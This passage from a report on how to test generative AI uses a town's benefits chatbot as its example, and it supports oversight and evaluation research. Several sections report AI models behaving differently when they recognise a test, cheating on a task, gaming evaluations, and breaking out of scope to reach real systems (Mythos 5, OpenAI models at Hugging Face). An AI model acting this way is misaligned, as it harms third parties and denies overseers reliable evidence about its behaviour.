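Models now distinguish tests from real use more often, according to Bengio and colleagues. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude Opus 4.7 voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 9% of the transcripts from one evaluation. Models may also recognise tests without mentioning it. In other work cited by Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic found signs of recognition in a model's internal activity on about 26% of the problems from SWE-bench Verified, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations that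 users had agreed to share. Such signs may become harder to find. In pre-release tests, the UK's AI Security Institute found that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded when they met a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task, both in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six handled these situations less well in the tests than in use. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them what the test was for changed their success rates substantially, and a correct description moved the rates in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. The gap between tests and use also tended to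 be largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

A small experiment a week later produced a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice describes a task that gives a model an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same sentence barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single task. The two findings may be compatible, since the added sentence tells the model it is being tested and also hints at what the test is for.

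Together, the studies suggest that test awareness can raise or lower a score, depending on the model and on what the tester appears to want, so testers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. The town probably has less to worry about than a company testing for deception, because a chatbot that lacks the right deadline can't supply it just because it detects a test. The town can still take the simple precaution of sending its test questions through the same chat window as residents' questions, with the same instructions and at the same pace.

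### Field trials

The most direct way to learn what a system does in use is to compare people who have it with people who don't. The town could show the chatbot to a random half of the visitors to its housing-benefit page and count how many in each half later submit a complete application. The difference would reflect everything that happens between the chatbot's answer and the application, including whether residents understood the answer.

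Such trials need many people. Suppose 60% of applications are complete without the chatbot, and the town hopes to raise this to 65%. The town would need about 1,500 applicants in each half of the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. To detect an improvement of one percentage point, it would need about 37,000 in each half, more than a town is likely to have in several years. Serious harm is usually much rarer than an incomplete form, so a trial of this size would miss most of it.

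Residents in the other half may ask ChatGPT instead. The trial would then compare the town's chatbot with a general assistant, which may be the choice residents really face. But the town would have to ask people what they used to interpret the result. Finally, by the end of a six-month trial, the provider may have replaced the model that was tested. The next section discusses when a change calls for a new test.

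### Tests built from real traffic

Once a system is in use, a tester can draw conversations at random from its records, remove personal details, have experts write reference answers, and use the questions to test the next version. The test tasks then resemble the real work, and a model may be less likely to recognise a test made of ordinary messages. Anthropic's finding that real conversations were rarely taken for tests suggests this, although the tester's instructions or artificial files and tools could still give the test away.

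Records also help to explain a gap. Suppose the chatbot got 95% of German questions and 85% of the others right before launch. With the expected split of 80 to 20, its overall accuracy was

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 85% = 93%

After three months, officers mark a random sample of real answers and find that only 88% are correct. The records show that 35% of the questions were in other languages, not 20%. The old results with the new shares would give

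0.65 × 95% + 0.35 × 85% = 91.5%

The change in languages therefore accounts for 1.5 of the five missing percentage points. The other 3.5 must come from something else, such as harder questions within each language, a change in the model or chance. The town could make this calculation only because it had separate results for each group.

The records leave out people who gave up on the chatbot or never tried it, and they don't show what happened to residents' claims. Residents may have disclosed an illness or a debt, so the town needs a legal basis for keeping their messages and careful limits on who reads them. As with any recorded conversation, testers can reliably reuse only the first message.

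A company can use its records to measure the gap between test results and behaviour in use. According to Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI is starting to do this for agents by tracking the difference between success rates in safety tests and in comparable real situations. Deciding which situations are comparable is the difficult part. If users mostly give agents easier tasks than the testers did, a difference in success rates may be due to the tasks rather than the models' behaviour.

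### Monitoring and incident reports

Monitoring finds problems that nobody thought to test for. It revealed the sycophantic update within days, but only after the model had reached users. Mondal and Bhardwaj add that monitoring may show that a clinical system has failed but not whether the fault lay in the model, how doctors used it or the hospital's procedures. A useful incident report therefore includes the conversation, the version of the system, what the person did next and what harm followed.

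Residents' reports are a poor basis for estimating how often something goes wrong. If the town receives 12 complaints about 20,000 answers, the failure rate could be higher than 12 in 20,000, because residents who trust a wrong answer have no reason to complain, and many will never learn that they missed out on money. With applicants' consent, the town could look for these unreported failures by checking a random sample of rejected or incomplete applications against the applicants' conversations.

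The town should turn each confirmed incident into a new test case, with variants that change the wording or the resident's circumstances. It should keep these cases separate from the random sample, as with the red team's findings. They show whether an old fault has returned, but a chatbot may pass them all only because those particular faults were repaired.

It is hard to say how well such feedback works across the industry. Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on whether current ways of managing AI risks work in practice, partly because incident reporting and monitoring are lacking. Several jurisdictions have recently introduced reporting rules, but it is too early to judge how useful they are.

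### Relating test scores to outcomes

Above all, testers lack measurements of how scores before release relate to outcomes in use. If the town knew that each extra percentage point of correct answers usually raised the share of complete applications by half a point, it could decide whether a better model was worth the price. At present, it can only assume that more correct answers are better.

Medicine has a comparable problem with biomarkers, measurements such as blood pressure that researchers use in place of slower outcomes such as strokes. A biomarker is useful only if trials have shown that a treatment's effect on it predicts the effect on patients. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose validating AI tests similarly, with shared records of what organisations expected from a system, how they tested it and what happened to its users. They want organisations to register their measures before deployment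 so that nobody can switch to more flattering ones afterwards.

Records of deployed systems alone would be misleading, because organisations mostly release systems that did well in tests. Among chatbots that all scored between 90% and 97%, scores may seem unrelated to outcomes even if a chatbot that scored 60% would have been much worse. Researchers therefore also need to study weaker systems, which they can do safely with invented cases, as Bean and colleagues did. A study with perhaps twenty models of very different quality, several kinds of test and a few thousand participants could show which scores predict how well people do. Researchers would have to repeat it with later models, because a test that predicts outcomes for one generation may not do so for the next.

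## Deciding what a pass permits, who tests, and when to test again

Once the town has its test results, someone has to decide whether residents may use the chatbot, and for what. That decision is easier to defend if the town settled before testing what results each use would require. Otherwise, officials who are keen to launch can argue that 87% is close enough.

### Setting the threshold from the harm

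The examples so far have assumed that the chatbot must answer 90% of questions correctly. The town can derive such a figure from the number of answers a year (n), the share of wrong answers that harm someone (a), and the number of people harmed each year that it is prepared to accept (H). The highest acceptable failure rate is then

p = H / (n · a)

Suppose residents ask 20,000 questions a year and one wrong answer in ten costs somebody money. In the other nine cases, the mistake is minor or the resident notices it. If the town accepts 200 losses a year, p is 200 / (20,000 × 0.1) = 10%, so the chatbot has to be at least 90% accurate. Accepting some losses can be reasonable because residents already lose money when they misread the current website. If the town estimates from old files that this happens only 100 times a year, the chatbot has to be at least 95% accurate to avoid making things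 worse. The least certain number is a, which the town has to guess until it has followed up real cases.

Rare but grave harm needs its own threshold. Suppose residents ask 200 questions a year about evictions, and the town accepts at most one dangerous answer to them in 50 years. The limit is then 1 / (200 × 50), or one in 10,000, and by the rule of three the town would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. The chatbot could instead pass these residents to staff, as suggested earlier. It would then stay within the limit if it missed at most 1% of the eviction questions and gave dangerous advice in at most 1% of those it missed. Testers will find few missed cases by chance, so they would have to write messages that mention an eviction only indirectly.

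### What a pass should state

A pass applies to one version of a system, in one use, on one date. Suppose the town tests 200 questions in each language group. The chatbot answers 190 German questions correctly, two more than the pass mark calculated earlier, but only 170 of the others. The town could publish this statement:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| System | The named model version, with its instructions and the collection of regulations it searches, all as of 2 November 2026 |
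| Use | Questions about housing benefit, typed in German on the town's website |
| Test | 2 to 13 November 2026, first attempt, marked by two benefits officers |
| Result | 190 of 200 correct; true accuracy at least 91.7%, with 95% confidence |
| Not covered | Other languages (170 of 200 correct, below the pass mark), and evictions, which go to staff |
| Valid until | November 2027, or an earlier change to the model, its tools or its users |

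The 95% means that a tester who used this method on many systems would set the lower limit too high in at most about 5% of cases. The method allows for chance in the choice of questions, but not for marking errors or a pilot that attracted unusual residents.

### Deciding on incomplete evidence

The German result is good enough to act on. In the other group, a chatbot that was 90% accurate would do this badly only about 2% of the time, so the town should assume that its chatbot is less accurate than that. The town knows even less about each language, because 200 questions across four main languages is only about 50 each.

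Refusing to launch is right when failures would be grave and nothing outside the model would catch them. Here, refusing would deprive German speakers of a service that passed its test. The town could launch in German only, which the evidence supports, but that would exclude the residents who probably have the most trouble with the website. Some of them will type in Turkish anyway, so the chatbot would have to recognise Turkish and refer them to someone.

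Staff could also check the answers in other languages before residents see them. At five minutes each, 4,000 answers a year would take about 333 hours. The checkers would have to correct at least a third of the wrong answers to raise accuracy from 85% to 90%. They may miss that target because people who approve one fluent answer after another tend to stop reading closely. The town can measure how many errors they correct by adding known wrong answers to the queue and removing them before they go out. It would also need checkers who read Arabic and Ukrainian, and residents would have to wait for their answers.

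A staged release limits the harm from faults that the test missed. If 5% of visitors get the chatbot at first, it gives about 83 answers a month, and a fault that affects one answer in 1,000 has a 92% chance of not appearing in the first month. If a quarter of visitors get it for three months, it gives 1,250 answers, and the fault has a 71% chance of appearing at least once, though somebody still has to notice it.

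Companies also stage releases to give others time to prepare. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, Anthropic found that its model Mythos could detect severe vulnerabilities in all major web browsers and operating systems. Anthropic gave the unreleased model to several organisations so they could secure their systems.

The town could reasonably launch in German for a quarter of visitors, have staff check the other answers, and expand after three months if a random sample of real answers still meets the requirement. It should also decide in advance who can switch the chatbot off and on what evidence. When nobody has written down what can stop a release, it is easier to do what OpenAI did before the GPT-4o update, when it let good user ratings outweigh its experts' unease.

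### Testing by the developer, a third party or the state

| Tester | Independence | Skill | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weak, because it profits from a pass | Knows the system best, but may share its builders' blind spots | Full |
| Paid third party | Depends on who chooses it, pays it and can dismiss it | Varies, but it can compare several clients | Whatever the client grants |
| State | No fee at stake, though the government may have other interests | Varies, but it may know secrets about weapons or attacks | By agreement or by law |

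Developers can overlook problems in their own work even when they publish a great deal about it. According to a blog post on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safety filters that it had not noticed earlier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test records for cases in which the company's models had reached real computer systems. The company found three incidents but missed a set of records that contained a fourth. It discovered those records while preparing material for METR, the evaluation group whose programming trials appeared earlier.

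Hiring an outside tester doesn't guarantee skill. All four incidents occurred in tests that the same outside partner built. The testers told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

Government testers make mistakes too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute could test the model without the safeguards on Anthropic's general releases. It had also deliberately allowed internet access, as it then did by default in such tests. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default.

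In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access, which *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) calls "employee-like". It also states that evaluators need expertise and should neither own shares in the company nor depend on it. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators moved into the company's offices and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

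Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared evaluators such as METR to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. A company can end a voluntary arrangement when the findings become inconvenient, which a bank can't do with its supervisors. Gyges also considers METR understaffed and too close to the company, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. But a law could give METR's successors authority that companies can't revoke, and they would still need the skills that METR is now developing.

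The town is both developer and tester, and probably can't afford much outside help. But housing benefit in Germany follows federal law, so the town could ask benefits officers from a neighbouring town to mark a sample of answers without showing them its own officers' verdicts.

### What METR could confirm about Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing harmful goals in high-stakes settings. According to the report, the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, severe unknown faults in their goals are very unlikely, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from most faults that did exist.

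In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from the models of July 2026 was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They could not confirm that training or safeguards had made the models safe, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

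The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Even so, examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but didn't use it.

An outside reviewer can agree with a conclusion and still reject the evidence for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing response as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence that emerged after the model's release,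 including METR's own tests.

By November, METR had seen extensive internal data on the same subject. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low in July, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public can't check most of METR's reasons. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and listed the kinds of important evidence it had to leave out.

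Deep access didn't settle the matter for METR either, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Redactions on this scale are avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, notes that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from marked exceptions.

In all three of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR ended up agreeing with the company's overall risk rating. This could be because the ratings were right or, as a sceptic might suspect, because METR is too close to Anthropic. Someone without access to the evidence can't easily tell which.

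### Which governments require tests

Governments have asked for far more testing than they have required. *A five-step roadmap* counts 11 jurisdictions, including the EU, India and Singapore, with an AI safety institute or similar body that tests general-purpose models. Korea and Singapore recently jointly tested AI agents for data leaks. But companies aren't obliged to submit their models just because such a body exists.

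In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. A June 2026 executive order added a framework under which companies can give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) welcomes the structure but criticises the order for not making it mandatory.

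The government soon showed that it could block a model anyway. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, discusses a June directive to halt foreign use of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, reports that the Commerce Department used export controls and that Anthropic had to withdraw both models until 1 July. Conner calls the result a licensing system in practice. As of mid-October, the government had not published the framework, so it was unclear which models were covered or whether companies could share those models with other governments. If they can't, an institute such as the UK's could lose access. Companies also can't prepare for a test without knowing its criteria.

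The EU requires tests of only some models. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document how they tested them and what they found, with some exemptions for open models. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, its provider must also evaluate it, including with adversarial tests. The provider can do this itself, although the voluntary code of practice generally expects outside evaluators as well. The Act calls for standardised protocols, but there are no standards yet.

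| Arrangement | Testing | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| State institutes | Tests of general-purpose models, often before release | Usually not |
| US agreements with five companies | Tests by CAISI before release | No |
| US framework of June 2026 | Government access up to 30 days before release | Officially no, but the government has blocked models by other means |
| EU, all general-purpose models | Documentation of tests and results | Yes, with exemptions for some open models |
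| EU, models with systemic risk | Evaluation, including adversarial tests | Yes, but without a passing score |

None of these rules would make the town test its chatbot. The chatbot doesn't decide claims, so it probably falls outside the EU's high-risk category, whose rules don't apply until December 2027 in any case. The provider's tests of the underlying model won't show whether the chatbot gives good advice on housing benefit.

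### What testing costs

In 2022, HELM, the Stanford benchmark study, compared 30 language models using over 17 million queries. It spent about $38,000 on fees for commercial models and used about 19,500 hours of processor time for open ones. In 2025, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, led by Princeton researchers, spent about $40,000 on only 21,730 runs by nine models, or about $1.84 per run. Agents are expensive to test because they may call the model dozens of times during one task, and each call has to process a growing record of their work.

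Labour costs matter more to the town. Even at $1.84 each, its 400 answers would cost only about $740. If an officer needs 15 minutes to write each reference answer, and two officers each need five minutes to mark each of the chatbot's answers, the test takes about 167 hours of officers' time. Many pairs in the Singapore pilot needed less time, but they mostly used model graders. The town's next test would be cheaper because most reference answers remain valid until the regulations change.

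Investigations at large developers cover far more data. After finding the fourth cybersecurity incident, Anthropic extended its search to about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which its model Claude then reviewed. Even at one cent per record, that review would have cost $92,000.

### What voids a result

A model update is the most obvious reason to test again. The town should use a fixed version where it can, but providers eventually retire old versions. Changes to the chatbot's instructions, or to the software that searches the regulations, can alter its answers just as much. New tools can create failures that the old test couldn't detect. For example, if the chatbot gains access to claims, it could reveal one resident's income to another even while answering every question correctly.

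A test result can stop being valid even if the system doesn't change. Suppose the town had certified only the overall score. With 20% of questions in other languages, the score was 93%, and the lower limit at 95% confidence was 90.8%. If that share rises to 35%, as in the earlier example, the same results give a score of 91.5% and a lower limit of 89.3%, which no longer demonstrates 90% accuracy. The lower limit falls to 90% when the share reaches about 28%, so the town could retest when the share approaches 25%. It should also retest after a change in the law, because previously correct answers may now be wrong.

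A test can also become too easy as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the company's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the tests to distinguish between them. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the test. A chatbot that gets nearly every housing-benefit question right has met the requirement, provided that the questions stayed secret and still resemble real ones. But once a model passes a test meant to show that it lacks a dangerous ability, the developer needs a harder test or has to rely on weaker evidence, such as staff surveys.

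### How much of an old result carries over

Repeating every test after every small change would be safe but expensive. The town could instead count each old result as a fraction w of a new one:

effective number of cases = new cases + w × old cases

If w is 0.5, the 200 old German questions are worth 100 new ones, so another 100 would bring the total back to 200. If w is 0, the town needs 200 new questions. Statisticians have methods for combining old and new data like this, but nobody knows what w should be when a provider updates a language model.

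Developers already make such judgements informally. In 2025, according to METR, Anthropic argued that a risk assessment of two Claude models also applied to future models within a stated scope. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic likewise uses experience with earlier models as evidence that newer ones are unlikely to have severe hidden faults, but concedes that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Even a small update can change how a model reacts to being tested, as happened between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 in peralice's experiment.

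A model's score can also stay the same after an update even though its answers change. The old and new versions might each get 10 of the same 200 questions wrong, with only four questions missed by both. Both versions would score 95%, although the update had turned six correct answers into wrong ones. After each update, the town should therefore rerun the old questions and compare the answers one by one, and also draw some new questions.

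Developers could help estimate w because they have test results for many successive versions. If they published how each version did on each question and what had changed between versions, researchers could see which properties each kind of update preserves. Knowledge of regulations might carry over well between versions while a tendency to cheat does not. A tester would then need a separate w for each property.

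## Why adoption outpaces knowledge of how to test

People adopt generative models faster than researchers learn how to test them. Proposed reasons include the speed of release, the short life of each model, outsiders' lack of access and developers' incentives. For example, publishing test results for successive model versions would help every tester, but developers would gain little from it and might help their competitors.

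### Fast releases and slow rules

A developer can offer a new model to anyone with an internet connection on the day it is ready, without building a factory or recruiting dealers. Standards take much longer, and the EU's first harmonised standard for AI arrived almost three and a half years after the request. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings*.

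Slow rules may also be out of date by the time they take effect. The AI Act uses the number of training operations to identify models with systemic risk, but Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a training threshold doesn't measure.

But the speed of release can't be the whole explanation, because it also makes mistakes quicker to reverse. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update in about a day, whereas a carmaker has to persuade owners to bring in their cars. Testers have also had four years since ChatGPT's release. The BSI told the Bundestag in May 2023 that test criteria, methods and tools were missing. Two years later, the Wissenschaftliche Arbeitsgruppe Nationaler Cyber-Sicherheitsrat (2025), a group of researchers that advises Germany's national cyber security council, was still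 calling for new test methods, criteria catalogues and certification schemes for generative AI.

### Studies that arrive too late

The same group notes that large models are often out of date within a few months. Studies with human participants usually take longer. Bean and colleagues ran their experiment on medical advice in autumn 2024 and published it in 2026, when far more capable models were available. Adoption can also make a study harder to run, as it did for METR's second trial of AI tools for programmers.

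This explains why there are few up-to-date assessments of particular products. It explains much less of the lack of testing methods, because methods go out of date more slowly. The formula for correcting a model grader's errors works for any grader, and Butler and Finelli's 1993 argument about extreme reliability still holds. A proven way to measure whether residents understand a chatbot's advice would probably still be useful after many chatbots had been replaced.

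Few researchers were working on such methods in the first year after ChatGPT's release. According to figures cited by Weidinger and colleagues, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023 considered how people interact with the systems, and fewer than 10% the wider context. Such studies are slow and expensive, so it matters who would pay for them.

### Who pays for knowledge of testing

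Suppose a reliable method for testing chatbots that answer questions about welfare benefits would cost €200,000 to develop and save each of 400 towns €2,000. The total saving would be €800,000, four times the cost. But a town that paid the full cost itself would lose €198,000, so each town waits for another to do it. Economists call this a public goods problem, and the usual remedy is for the state or an association to pay.

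Developers also have reasons not to delay a release for more testing. Bengio and colleagues note that many harms from AI fall on people other than the developer, and that a company that delays may lose customers to a less careful rival. Liability is also unclear when a model's developer, the maker of the application and the organisation using it have all contributed to a harm.

Still, developers pay for some research on testing. The paper by Weidinger and colleagues has co-authors from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Hugging Face and Anthropic, and OpenAI has published its own comparison of safety tests with real use. The theory of public goods predicts that companies will fund some of this work, but too little, and will favour questions whose answers they can use themselves. A developer needs to know whether its model beats a rival's or could help someone build a weapon, but has less reason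 to find out whether test scores predict how many people receive their housing benefit.

The available figures suggest that far more money goes into developing AI models than into research on testing them. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. They say training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that at this rate the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027. *Vertrauenswürdige KI und Sprachtechnologie*, a brochure from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), gives a total budget of €32 million for MISSION KI, a German programme to promote trustworthy AI. Only part of that pays for research on testing. The British government announced a larger sum in 2023, an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute.

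These figures are not directly comparable, because they leave out what companies spend on testing, and a good test need not cost as much as the model. But public budgets for training can also be much larger than those for testing. In a 2023 question to its experts, the Bundestag committee cited an industry association's estimate that Germany needed to invest €300 million in computers for training AI, more than nine times the budget of MISSION KI.

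### How long outside testers get

If competition discourages caution, we would expect developers to spend less time on testing as competition intensifies. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time. GPT-4 had undergone six months of testing, while testers had only days for the new o3 model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarises the report. Sources attributed the change to OpenAI's wish to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester called it "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

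The public record is less clear-cut. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collects the times that companies and outside testers have disclosed. An AI model did the research and a person made spot checks, so the list may contain errors. It includes these cases:

| Model | Outside testers | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red team | About two and a half months |
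| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks, depending on the account |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing, with access four weeks before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
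| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The times fell sharply during 2024 and have since varied without a steady trend. METR had about three weeks to test o3, so the "days" in the *Financial Times* report can't have applied to every tester. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Of the models in this table released since September 2024, only GPT-5 came close. The safety organisation Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop.

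These figures fit the theory that competition shortens testing, but they don't prove it. Companies now release several models a year, and a small update may need less testing than GPT-4 did. The list also excludes models without a disclosed testing time and doesn't show how long developers tested their models themselves.

Even a much longer testing period before release would miss some problems. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model runs, and outsiders can't assess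 these through a chat window.

### What access can and can't solve

Bengio and colleagues describe a large gap between what developers know and what outsiders can find out. Developers know which data they used, which safety problems came up and how the model performed in internal tests. They also have more capable models than the public does. According to the DFKI brochure, limited access to training data, methods and settings makes it hard for researchers to understand why a language model gives a particular answer.

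Access has improved this year. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for its pilot assessment. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but notes that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

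More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how such arrangements should work. The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also want each company to admit several evaluation organisations and let them explain where they disagree. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies provide access and let it use their models for free. This protects METR's independence but means it needs other funding to pay its staff.

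Access is of little use unless auditors know what to look for. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* cites Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo says a million documents can be as useless to auditors as none, and that they mainly need to talk to employees. He also thinks an audit team needs expertise matching every role in development, and such people are scarce.

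Researchers lack validated tests even for open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine because their developers publish the trained parameters. Lack of access is therefore not the main reason for the gap. The problems of describing open-ended inputs, judging free text and predicting real outcomes are the same for open and closed models. The town, for example, can examine every answer its chatbot gives and still not know how to relate the chatbot's test score to residents' applications.

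More access to leading companies wouldn't supply the missing methods either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of how humans might lose control of AI "nascent" and points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on the existing tests only because its training taught it to game them. Cotra worries that companies and governments are planning to verify safety claims before anyone has established how.

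### Boilers, medicines and cars

Other technologies also spread before anyone knew how to test them properly. Steam boilers on American riverboats were exploding in the early nineteenth century, and engineers disagreed about why. In 1830, the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia began to investigate, and the US Treasury funded its experiments through one of the federal government's first grants for technical research. The investigators measured, among other things, how boiler iron lost strength as it got hotter. They reported in 1836 and 1837, but Congress passed only a weak inspection law in 1838 and waited until 1852 to pass a strict one.

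In Germany, a boiler explosion at a Mannheim brewery in 1865 prompted local boiler owners to found an inspection society the following year. Similar societies elsewhere developed into the TÜV organisations, which now inspect cars, lifts and many other things. TÜV AUSTRIA, whose AI certification scheme was mentioned earlier in this report, also began by inspecting boilers, in 1872.

Drug testing in the United States followed a similar course. Weidinger and colleagues describe the chemist Harvey Wiley, who spent several years feeding volunteers, known as the "Poison Squad", food containing suspect chemicals. They argue that only a central agency had the resources for such long studies. They link Wiley's campaign to a 1938 drug safety law, but he died in 1930, and his main success was a law passed in 1906. The 1938 law followed the deaths of more than 100 people from a liquid medicine containing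 a poisonous solvent. Its maker had not tested whether it was toxic, because no law required this. The 1938 law made manufacturers show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. They did not have to show that it worked until 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

With cars, the authorities first focused on drivers, through licences, lessons and laws against drunk driving. As deaths kept rising, the lawyer Ralph Nader and others campaigned for safer vehicles, and in 1966 Congress passed a law that led to a national testing agency. The agency later estimated that vehicle safety measures had saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, though not all of these can be attributed to the law because the count starts six years before it passed.

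In all three cases, effective testing institutions came after many deaths, so the lag in testing generative AI is not unusual. But these cases give little reason to expect that such institutions will develop for generative AI by themselves. A boiler explosion is obvious and destroys the owner's valuable property, which gave the Mannheim owners a reason to pay for inspections. A wrong answer about housing benefit costs the town nothing, and the resident may never discover it. Testers of generative models also have no equivalent of the boiler inspectors' simple test, which was to fill the boiler with water, raise the pressure above its working level and look for leaks.

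### Two dilemmas about timing

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British philosopher David Collingridge described why societies often act late. While a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they can't foresee its harmful effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a city could have planned for fewer cars in 1910, but few people then could foresee the traffic and pollution. By 1970, its suburbs, shops and jobs depended on driving.

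Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act before they have good evidence, they may impose rules that don't work and are hard to remove, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may be harmed in the meantime. Waiting is a problem in Collingridge's dilemma because change gets harder as dependence grows, whereas the main problem with waiting in the evidence dilemma is that harm may come before proof does.

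A developer can replace a generative model on its own servers overnight, and in that respect models are easier to change than cars. But a few models now support applications in healthcare, finance, education and many other fields, and Bengio and colleagues note that fixing a fault after release can disrupt all of them. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Users also come to depend on the technology, as METR found when software developers refused to give up their AI tools for a study. This makes the dilemma worse, because researchers may be unable to measure the effects of a technology that people won't stop using.

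Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct, since people will inevitably make mistakes when they know so little. The town could keep its telephone advice line and avoid a contract that ties it to one model. Governments could begin with rules that produce evidence, such as a duty to report incidents, because these are useful even if the risks turn out to be small.

### Casual and critical uses

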